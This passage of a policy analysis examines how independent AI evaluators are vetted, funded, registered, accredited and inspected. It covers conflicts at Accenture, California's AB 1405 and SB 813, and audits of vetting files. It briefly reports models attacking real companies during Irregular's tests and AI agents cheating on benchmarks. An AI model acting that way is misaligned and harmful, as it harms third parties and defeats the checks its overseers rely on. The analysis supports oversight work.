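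The conflict would exist even if Anthropic never pressured Accenture. If Faculty's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture's clients might postpone projects that Accenture sells. Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, which it announced eight days before the Anthropic deal, according to TechInformed's *Accenture, Anthropic expand Claude partnership with 30,000 employee training program*. The OpenAI partnership gives Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but Accenture profits from both companies' sales and has little to gain from alarming customers about either.

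Anthropic itself is paying Accenture mainly because no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. In September, Anthropic was also discussing pilots that METR and other nonprofits would pay for with their own money, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic would prefer pooled funding, which has precedents and makes an evaluator less dependent on any one funder. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends the example of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when steam boiler owners jointly paid for inspections.

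The lack of pooled funding explains why Anthropic pays an evaluator, but not why it chose Accenture, a business partner. Anthropic cites Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI in practice. Accenture can also supply far more staff than a nonprofit like METR. Both are real advantages, and Anthropic has brought in METR as well. Accenture plans to work for other developers too, although Reuters reported proposals to bar embedded evaluators from serving two developers at once.

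The letter's signatories have interests of their own. They include the heads of Transluce and Vals AI, which could compete with Accenture for evaluation work and would gain if the condition excluded Accenture. The condition may still be right, but the Forum's members shouldn't be the only people who decide how to apply it.

Some evaluators cap the share of their revenue that comes from developers. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10 percent of the research group's annual total. Accenture would stay under such a cap despite its conflict, because its annual revenue is around $70 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the average of $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue. Faculty is much smaller and could depend heavily on the contract, so a checker should apply the cap to the unit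 that does the work.

A checker should also ask Accenture whether evaluators' bonuses depend on sales of Claude, and whether the people who manage the Anthropic account can see or change a draft report. Employment contracts and document logs could confirm the answers. The checker could also compare Accenture's reports with METR's. If METR repeatedly found serious problems in areas where Accenture had the same access and found none, Anthropic's board should ask why.

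### Former developer staff as evaluators

People who have worked for a developer often make better evaluators because they know where its systems are likely to fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's view that some of the flaws it found in its first embedded assessment at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The METR evaluator gained that knowledge during three weeks inside the company, but a former employee might have had it from the first day.

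Former staff also lead several of the organisations that want more outside scrutiny. Miles Brundage, once a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to campaign for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman sees such careers as a revolving door. But people may equally have left because they wanted stronger oversight, and readers can't tell from a CV which explanation is right.

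Former staff may still own shares in the developer, have friends there or hope to go back. Some may instead be biased against it, since someone the developer dismissed might enjoy finding fault with it. The checker should therefore ask how the job ended and find out what shares the person kept.

The best evidence on such moves comes from finance, mostly on people who go to work for a company they once assessed, and it is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that US companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals. These accounting adjustments, which ordinary business doesn't explain, can be a sign of manipulated profits. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such problem at companies that hired financial executives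 straight from their auditor.

A study of credit ratings is closer to the case of an evaluator with a job offer. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined rating-agency analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before moving. The study would be hard to repeat on AI evaluators, because it is rare for several of them to assess the same model in a comparable way. But an evaluator with a job offer has the same motive, and AI developers can offer very large salaries.

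Since 2002, US law has barred an audit firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that audit at the firm within the previous year. California has a 12-month employment rule for AI auditors. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, though their aim is to protect the developer's secrets after an evaluator leaves. A waiting period could protect evaluators' secrets too. SecureBio keeps some test tasks private so that developers can't prepare models for them, and an employee who moved to a developer would know those tasks.

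A total ban on hiring former developer staff would exclude too many qualified people in a field this short of them. A narrower limit could follow audit rules, under which someone who joins an audit firm from a client may not work on the audit of any period when they were employed there. If two of an evaluator's 25 technical staff had recently left OpenAI, it could keep both off its OpenAI assessments and still have 23 people for them. The two could explain OpenAI's systems to their colleagues, provided they broke no confidentiality agreement, and work on other developers' models if they had sold their OpenAI shares. Anyone who starts talking to a developer about a job should tell their manager that day and stop work on its assessment, as US accounting ethics rules require of auditors.

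## What registers and accreditation confirm

Few buyers have time to phone former clients, compare lists of payments and plant fifty flaws for every evaluator they consider, so most would rather rely on a credential showing that somebody else has checked. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, complains in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell from outside whether a firm is equipped for the work, and that its staff may have impressive LinkedIn profiles but no practical experience. Fathom sponsored one of the California laws described below, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but most buyers do have little to go on except reputation.

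### What each badge proves

An evaluator's website might display its lead tester's security certificate, a national body's accreditation of its laboratory, and a registration number from the state of California.

A personal certificate shows that its holder met the issuer's requirements on a certain date, often by passing an exam. It proves nothing about her colleagues, and she takes it with her if she leaves the organisation. Organisations can also hold certificates, but these usually concern how they are run. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, shows that a company has a suitable system for managing its use or development of AI, but not that the company can find flaws in a model.

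Accreditation is a finding that an organisation is competent to carry out only a listed set of activities, known as its scope. A laboratory accredited to test payment terminals has not thereby shown that it can test an AI model for biological risks. Buyers should therefore read the scope before giving the accreditation any weight.

A registration number may show only that the firm filled in a form and paid a fee. It proves more if officials check the form.

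Evaluation methods need evidence separate from the credentials of the people and firms using them. An accreditor can ask whether a laboratory has validated a test, meaning shown that it measures what it should. But competent staff at an accredited firm could still be using a test that was validated on chatbots and may not work on AI agents, which act over many steps.

An organisation that issues certificates may itself be accredited by another body. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has accredited the standards company BSI to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the first accreditation of its kind. If BSI certified an AI evaluator, UKAS would have assessed BSI and BSI would have assessed the evaluator's management, but neither would necessarily have checked whether the evaluator notices flaws planted to test it.

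### California's register of AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 (Chapter 178, Statutes of 2026) on 9 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer follows its framework would probably count. A contractor who tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks probably wouldn't have to register, because she is testing the model and not the developer's compliance. Much of the work of red-teamers and evaluators may therefore fall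 outside the register.

An auditor that registers must supply:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

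It may redact trade secrets from the procedure, and it has 90 days to update its entry after a material change.

The list doesn't include past failures or discipline, so an auditor doesn't have to mention withdrawn reports, lawsuits, contracts that clients ended early or penalties from another regulator. The auditor also doesn't have to name its staff. A firm with Irregular's history could register and describe its procedures accurately without mentioning that models had attacked real companies during its tests.

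The law doesn't require anyone to verify the entries, either. The agency must issue a registration number, publish what the auditor supplied, and add a notice that registration isn't a state endorsement. It can adopt regulations, so it could decide to check accreditations with the bodies that granted them. Unless it does, the register will consist of self-reported history, like the AEF-1 checklist. Buyers can still use an entry as a list of claims to confirm at the source.

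AB 1405 sets stricter requirements for the audits themselves. Each report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access or evidence. The auditor must keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years, so there should be enough material to check an old audit if the auditor agrees to share it.

#### The 12-month employment rule

An auditor may not assign someone to audit a company if that person worked there in the previous 12 months and the job involved material responsibility for, or a material role in, the subject of the audit. A safety engineer who left a developer in March 2029 couldn't audit its safety controls until March 2030. A former payroll clerk could audit them immediately, unless another tie would impair the audit's independence.

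The 12-month rule only covers jobs before the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterward. The final law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. An auditor who hopes to do that has a motive to be lenient, like the credit-rating analysts who inflated their future employers' ratings.

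#### Misconduct reports and removal

Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep these reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and share them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It may investigate a report but doesn't have to. Auditors must not stop employees from reporting suspected violations or retaliate against those who do.

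The law doesn't require the agency to publish the reports, so a buyer could see a clean entry for an auditor with several complaints against it. There is a good reason to keep unproven complaints private, since some may be malicious, but the law doesn't require the agency to publish violations it has confirmed either.

If an auditor violates the law, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. A removed auditor can no longer sell covered audits. However, the agency only has to publish details of currently registered auditors, so a removed firm might disappear from the website. The law also doesn't stop the same people from registering a new company. A buyer should therefore ask a firm's founders which other audit companies they have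 run, and whether any lost its registration.

#### Licensed accountants

Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California must also register, but they largely follow their own profession's rules. They count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and report content if they follow accounting standards and the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back.

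The Board publishes disciplinary action against accountants, so a buyer can learn more about an accountant's past conduct than about an AI specialist's. Accountants also have to pass exams to get a licence, but the licence doesn't show that they can test a model. The accounting standards require competence for each job, so a buyer should ask the firm which of its staff have the technical skills and how it knows.

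### What SB 813 adds

Newsom signed SB 813 (Chapter 179) on the same day, creating a more selective status for AI auditors called "independent verification organisation". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, but sets no date for approving the first organisation.

Applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed methods and any documents the agency needs to verify their claims. How thoroughly the agency checks these claims will depend on procedures it has yet to write. It must consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks from AI, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the applicant at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the results.

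These minimum criteria don't include past failures, but the agency could still ask about them on the application form. An applicant that answered falsely would risk losing its status, because the agency must consider material misrepresentations when it decides whether to suspend or end that status. It must also consider conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. An open internet connection like Irregular's could well count as a lapse in cybersecurity.

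Approved organisations must report annually on their methods and on any changes to their application information or to relevant funding and governance. The first report comes no sooner than 12 months after approval.

Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. A developer may still want an audit in case someone sues it over harm caused by its model, because the law makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

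Developers will also have a say in the criteria. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know a lot about competent testing, but their employers would benefit from criteria that favour undemanding evaluators. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, which should make it easier to see whose advice it took.

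### Illinois: the developer chooses

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The requirement applies to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

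The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. Read literally, this requires a firm to have worked with such people, but not to assign them to the audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether selling joint products, as Accenture and Anthropic do, would disqualify an auditor.

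Illinois keeps no register of auditors, and the Act doesn't require a state agency to approve an auditor before the audit. The developer decides whether its auditor is competent.

Each report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer has to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. If the names aren't redacted, outsiders will be able to check each person's qualifications and past work, which they can't do from an entry in California's register. But they can only make these checks after the audit is over.

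### Singapore, the EU and the UK

Of the new schemes, Singapore's is the closest to real accreditation. It is run by the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of a government agency, whose page *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes how the scheme assesses testing firms' technical competence and "operational readiness" against a defined scope. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that a minister announced the programme on 18 May, with a launch due by the third quarter of the year.

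The AI Verify Foundation now describes the accreditation programme in the present tense, which suggests that it has opened, but it is unclear whether any firm has passed. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) names six firms that have shown interest, including the accounting firm PwC and the testing specialist Resaro. A buyer shouldn't treat a firm's presence on that list as proof of accreditation.

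Singapore's programme to certify private AI testing firms follows a trial in which it tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The programme is meant for testing systems in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring. A firm that can stop a bank's chatbot from leaking customer data may not know how to test whether an unreleased model could help build a weapon. A developer that needs the second kind of test should check that the firm's scope includes it.

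The EU's Code of Practice sets qualifications for evaluators but doesn't list who meets them. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential business information. Developers apply these criteria themselves and explain their choice to the EU's AI Office, so one with low standards could accept a weak evaluator unless the Office objects.

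The British government has focused on individuals. Its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance compared certifying professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting organisations. It proposed starting with the groundwork for a profession, including a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the required skills, which could later support certification.

*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, reports that the cost of certification has been a barrier for many firms. Standards for certifying assurance processes may also be too static for such a fast-changing field. UKAS could accredit organisations for competence, impartiality and consistency, but only against global technical standards, and ICAEW considers this reliance the main drawback.

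### What the ISO standards demand of staff

Two international standards set out how an accreditor can judge competence. One, ISO/IEC 17025, applies to testing laboratories of all kinds. A laboratory must document the education, training, knowledge, skills and experience needed for each job that affects its results. It must also ensure that staff meet those requirements, authorise them for particular tasks and keep monitoring their competence. The standard sets no minimum degree or number of years, because it has to suit laboratories that test drinking water as well as those that test software.

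Its most useful requirement for AI is that laboratories compare their results with other laboratories' results, where possible and appropriate. Often an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and sees which get the wrong answer. The equivalent for AI evaluators would be a shared test seeded with known flaws.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to deal with faulty work, which can include telling the customer and recalling the results. Accreditors can inspect the records but don't normally publish them. A buyer can ask to see a summary of recalled results from the past few years.

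ISO/IEC 42006 applies more narrowly, to bodies such as BSI that certify companies' AI management systems. It adds requirements about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It requires the people who conduct audits, review applications or decide on certificates to have suitable knowledge of AI. This helps a buyer judge whether to trust an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it isn't evidence that a red-teamer can break a model's safeguards.

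### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Self-declared or verified | Individuals or organisations | Past failures included | Public or private | Power to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's register (AB 1405) | Self-declared | Mostly organisations; staff need not be named | No | Entries public; misconduct reports need not be | Yes, after notice and a chance to respond |
| California's verification organisations (SB 813) | The agency gets documents to verify claims | Organisations | Not in the minimum criteria; the agency could add them | Criteria public; applications need not be | Yes, by suspension or termination |
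| Illinois audits (SB 315) | The developer judges | Organisations, with a list of the people on each audit | No | Redacted reports public | No register to remove anyone from |
| Singapore's programme | Verified by the foundation | Organisations | Unclear | Recognition intended for customers to see | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer judges and explains its choice | Either | No | Explanation goes to the AI Office | No register to remove anyone from |
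| UK roadmap | Not yet decided | Individuals first | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Verified, if the laboratory is accredited | Organisations, including their staff's competence | Records of faulty work, which assessors can inspect | Accreditation usually public; records private | Yes, by the accreditor |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Verified, if the certifier is accredited | Organisations that certify others | Complaints, which assessors can inspect | Accreditation usually public; records private | Yes, by the accreditor |

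None of these schemes clearly shows a buyer an evaluator's past failures, so the buyer still needs to question former clients. Accreditation can replace some checks on competence if its scope covers the work the buyer needs.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

California's register will resemble a licence in that auditors must be on it to sell covered audits, but they don't have to pass a test to join. Under full licensing, a public body would set minimum qualifications, check that each evaluator met them, and withdraw the licence of anyone who fell short.

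Licensing evaluators has support from industry and in Congress. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a framework in which Anthropic asked governments to explore such licensing. It also describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which a national centre would license verification organisations and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year.

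One argument for licensing is that it would give evaluators more to lose by being dishonest. A contractor who invents test results today may lose one client and find another who never hears about it, but a licensed contractor could lose the right to work. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations made a similar argument when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They wanted auditors to hold professional credentials and face consequences for misconduct, and complained that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". That criticism was fair, but it can also serve to postpone audits indefinitely, since a profession is unlikely to develop while few companies have to hire its members.

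A licensing body could also afford larger and more reliable tests than any single developer, because it could spread the cost over the whole field. Suppose evaluators must find at least 60 percent of planted flaws to pass. With ten flaws, an evaluator who finds half of all flaws in the long run would pass about 38 percent of the time, and one who finds 70 percent would fail about 15 percent of the time. With 50 flaws, the weaker evaluator would pass only about 10 percent of the time, and the stronger one would fail about 5 percent of the time. The licensing body would have to replace the flaws regularly in case the answers leaked.

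The main argument against licensing is that it would favour large firms. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, warned that overly strict or concentrated credentials could artificially restrict the supply of evaluators. If a licence cost $150,000 a year in fees and staff time, a nonprofit with a budget of $1 million would spend 15 percent of it on the licence, while the expense would be negligible for Accenture. The burden would grow if each state had its own scheme. TechNet, one of the three trade associations that opposed the earlier version of AB 1405, told the committee that Ohio and Connecticut were already pursuing similar but distinct schemes.

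There is little evidence yet on how much this would happen. Specialist firms and PwC have shown interest in Singapore's programme, but that doesn't commit them to taking part. The effect would be serious because the field has only a few dozen organisations. If several small nonprofits gave up, developers might be left with evaluators that also sell them other services.

Licensing could also lock in bad methods. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always has to help clients define what a good result is, because clear standards don't exist. Brown said there is no agreed measure of how much testing is enough. If a regulator had fixed a list of approved benchmarks in 2025, licensed evaluators might still be using some that AI agents can cheat on. NTIA suggested that openness about methods may be the most important check on quality, whether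 or not evaluators have credentials.

This second objection applies much more to rules about methods than to rules about conduct. However much the tests change, evaluators will still need to keep their raw results, disclose withdrawn findings and refuse payment that depends on the outcome. When California writes the regulations for its register, it could therefore require auditors to disclose past failures. It could also publish the violations it confirms and charge small nonprofits less, since the law caps the fees but doesn't require them to be equal.

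A skills test should not become compulsory until independent examiners have tried it on working evaluators and shown that those who pass find more real flaws than those who fail. Otherwise it might exclude good evaluators for lacking skills the job doesn't need. Singapore's voluntary programme could supply some of this evidence if the foundation published how accredited firms performed on identical tests. Licence holders would also need continuing supervision, which a separate proposal would provide through a body that inspects AI auditors.

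## Auditing the checks across developers and evaluators

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says the nonprofit does background and reference checks when it hires. That is more than most evaluators publish, but it doesn't show how many staff went through the checks, or what METR did when a referee raised a concern. A client, board or regulator that wants to know has to examine the files or have someone else do it.

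### Working through the files

An outside auditor of vetting could proceed like this:

1. Read the vetting policy and turn it into a list of what each file should contain, such as "two past employers confirmed before access began".
2. Build a list of everyone who should have a file, using payroll, contractors' invoices and system logins. The vetting team's own list would leave out anyone the team forgot.
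3. Draw names at random from that list and ask for the files the same day, so that nobody has time to tidy them.
4. Compare the date of each check with the date on which the person first logged in.
5. Repeat some of the checks at the source.
6. Examine every exception, including waived checks and provisional access. Find out who approved it, why, and whether it ended on time.
7. Follow every adverse finding from the first alert to the final decision, and confirm that any change in the person's access really happened.

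Exceptions deserve attention because routine files are usually the tidiest. Suppose a developer's policy allows two weeks of provisional access, and the auditor finds nine people who have it, six of them for more than three months. The written policy is sound, but the developer is letting people work unvetted. The auditor should also check whether the managers who approved the extensions were the ones who needed the work done.

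A complete lack of adverse findings is suspicious in a large organisation. If a developer has screened 500 people and never recorded a concern, its screen may not work, or staff may be settling problems without writing them down. METR says it keeps a log of confidentiality slips and near misses and reviews them. An auditor should ask to see that log and worry more about an empty one than one with a dozen minor entries.

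Audits of this kind can find many gaps. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported on a random sample of files behind top-secret clearances that the Defense Department had decided in July 2008. It estimated that 87 percent of about 3,500 investigation reports lacked at least one required document, most often confirmation of past employment. Investigators may still have done the undocumented checks, but the officials who decided on the clearances couldn't have known whether they had.

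### How many files to read

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff and an auditor reads 59 randomly drawn files without finding a defect. If 5 percent of all files were defective, the chance of drawing 59 clean files in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. A higher defect rate would make that result even less likely, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. Fifty-eight files would not quite be enough, since the chance would then be 5.1 percent.

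To rule out a defect rate of p with 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) clean files, rounded up.

| Defect rate to rule out | Clean files needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Five percent of 2,000 is 100 people, so a clean sample of 59 is compatible with several dozen staff whom nobody vetted properly. If 40 files were defective, the sample would still come back clean about 30 percent of the time. If the auditor finds one defect among the 59, they can conclude with the same confidence only that the defect rate is below about 8 percent. To allow for one defect and still support the 5 percent limit, the auditor should plan a sample of 93 in advance, because adding files until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

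A random sample can also miss the people who matter most. If 20 of the 2,000 staff can copy a model's weights, a random sample of 59 has about a 55 percent chance of including none of them. The auditor should read the files of all 20 and sample from the rest.

Sampling files makes little sense for an evaluator with 30 staff. If one file is defective, a sample of 15 has a 50 percent chance of including it, and the auditor would need to read 29 to have at least a 95 percent chance. Reading the last file takes about another hour. One unvetted person is also a larger problem at an evaluator this size, because that person may be one of the few who work inside a developer.

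### Clean files without real checks

Reading a file can't establish that a recorded check was actually made. A file may contain the note "Former employer phoned 3 March, dates confirmed" even if nobody made the call. In 2013, the inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that then ran most federal background investigations, told Congress that a contractor's employee had falsified some 1,600 credit checks. The investigator who had vetted her was convicted of falsifying reports in a separate case.

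An auditor can catch invented checks by repeating them, but what the auditor can claim depends on how many are repeated. If the auditor reads 59 files, contacts the universities and former employers in only ten of them, and finds the records confirmed in all ten, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 26 percent of files contain an invented check. To lower that figure to 5 percent, the auditor would have to repeat the checks in all 59 files and find all of them confirmed.

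Records that the vetting team doesn't control take less work to consult. A screening company's invoices show how many reports it sold, so a developer with 300 criminal-record reports on file and invoices for only 210 needs to explain the difference. Phone and email logs can show whether anyone contacted a referee. File timestamps can show that one employee approved 80 files in ten minutes.

With the board's permission, an auditor could also test the vetting team by submitting an invented applicant with a false doctorate. It would be a serious finding if the applicant were offered access, though catching one such applicant proves little about the team.

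### USIS and its unfinished investigations

The best-known case of incomplete checks passed off as complete is US Investigations Services (USIS). It was part of OPM until the government privatised it in 1996, and it became the largest private supplier of federal background investigations. In 2007 it investigated Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, and in 2011 it reinvestigated Edward Snowden, who later leaked secrets from the National Security Agency.

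In a complaint filed in January 2014, the Justice Department alleged that USIS had submitted at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as complete between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 percent of its submissions in that period. The contract required a trained reviewer to examine each investigation before it went to OPM, and the government said that USIS had used software to release cases that hadn't been through the full review. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing". Because the complaint was mainly about missing reviews, it doesn't show that investigators skipped the interviews in all 665,000 cases.

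USIS had a strong incentive to do this because OPM paid for each case when USIS submitted it as complete. According to the complaint, senior managers pushed staff to clear cases in time to meet revenue targets. OPM also paid USIS nearly $12 million in bonuses for its performance from 2008 to 2010.

Blake Percival, a manager at USIS, said that the company had dismissed him for refusing to take part. In July 2011 he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The complaint says that OPM questioned USIS that year about computer records suggesting that nobody had properly reviewed many reports, and that the company blamed software problems.

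The case ended in August 2015 without any finding of liability. USIS's parent company, by then bankrupt, gave up at least $30 million that it said OPM owed it, or about $45 for each disputed investigation.

OPM made the most important reform in February 2014, when it ruled that only federal employees could do the final quality review. Until then, USIS staff working under a separate contract had taken part in OPM's own reviews. Congress also gave OPM's inspector general access to more money for auditing investigations. OPM let its contracts with USIS lapse later in 2014, after a cyberattack on the company. A new federal bureau took over background investigations in 2016, and the work moved to the Defense Department in 2019, although contractors still do much of it.

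AI developers could easily repeat the mistake. If a developer pays a screening company for each finished file and a recruiter for each tester who starts on time, both have a reason to call unfinished files complete. The person who reviews the files should work for neither the screening company nor the recruiter, and staff who are pressured to skip checks need someone outside their own management to report it to.

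### How the US inspects its auditors

A file audit can show whether an evaluator vetted its people, but not whether those people did good work. Financial auditors in the US face inspections that cover the work itself. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom that their auditors had failed to stop. The Board, a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects most others at least once every three years.

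Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers for selected parts of each and question the audit team. They record a serious deficiency if the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the company's accounts were correct.

In its 2024 inspections, the Board found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. The rate for the four largest US firms fell from 26 to 20 percent. These figures can't be interpreted like the result of the 59-file sample, because inspectors choose most audits for review because they look risky. The rate for all audits is therefore probably lower, and changes from year to year may partly reflect which audits inspectors chose.

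Research on whether inspection improves audits is fairly encouraging. Some countries refused to let the Board inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the US, which let researchers compare them with countries that allowed inspection. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors in countries open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2017) found that auditors whom inspectors had criticised over internal controls then reported control problems more often at clients whose accounts later proved wrong. Both studies measure what auditors did, not how much fraud they prevented. The countries that refused inspection may also have differed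 in other ways.

Inspection works badly when firms know what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect. Some of the information came through former Board employees whom KPMG had hired. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised working papers for audits they had already completed. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on internal training exams.

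### A similar body for AI auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a comparable institution for companies that audit AI developers. Published in January, the paper calls for regular outside audits of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to confidential information. To keep the quality of those audits high, it recommends three further steps:

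- a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that the government approves and the power to hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation
- an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities
- independent published analysis of how good audits and auditors are, paid for by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers

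The paper also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor relies on information from the developer. At the lowest of four assurance levels, which they regard as the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on it. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. By the same logic, an audit of vetting that relies on a developer's summary would rank near the bottom, below one that repeats the checks with the original sources.

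Many people who would be subject to the proposal support it. Its long list of contributors includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although being listed doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation. Their support is useful evidence that evaluators would accept inspection, but evaluators would also have an interest in how strict it was.

The accounting model may not fit AI evaluation. Accounting inspectors compare an auditor's work with detailed standards that the profession took decades to write, whereas AI evaluators don't agree on how much testing is enough. Without such standards, an inspector might check only whether the paperwork is complete, which is the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues want to avoid. Seeded tests would help because they measure what an evaluator finds, which doesn't require agreement on how evaluators should look for it.

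Finding inspectors would also be difficult. A field with a few dozen organisations can't spare many experts, and inspectors would know most of the people they inspected and might later want to work for them. The KPMG case involved such a move in a profession with far more people to choose from. Inspectors would also have to judge the software that evaluators rely on. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

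Cost is a weaker objection, at least for small evaluators. The PCAOB gets most of its money from fees on listed companies and brokers, and larger companies pay more. A similar body for AI could charge developers based on revenue and inspect nonprofits for free. Political support may be harder to secure. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The provision failed only because it broke the Senate's rules on what a budget bill may contain. A new body would be easier to close because it would lack the PCAOB's two decades of history.

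On balance, an inspectorate is worth trying in a modest form. It could start by reading evaluators' files, repeating a sample of their tests and publishing the results. It could take on the power to revoke accreditation only after it has shown that its judgements are reliable.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluation has developed faster than any plan to supervise it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. METR's list of updates had no entry for the arrangement as of 5 November, so the details come mostly from Anthropic.

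The six have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. However, it says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them.

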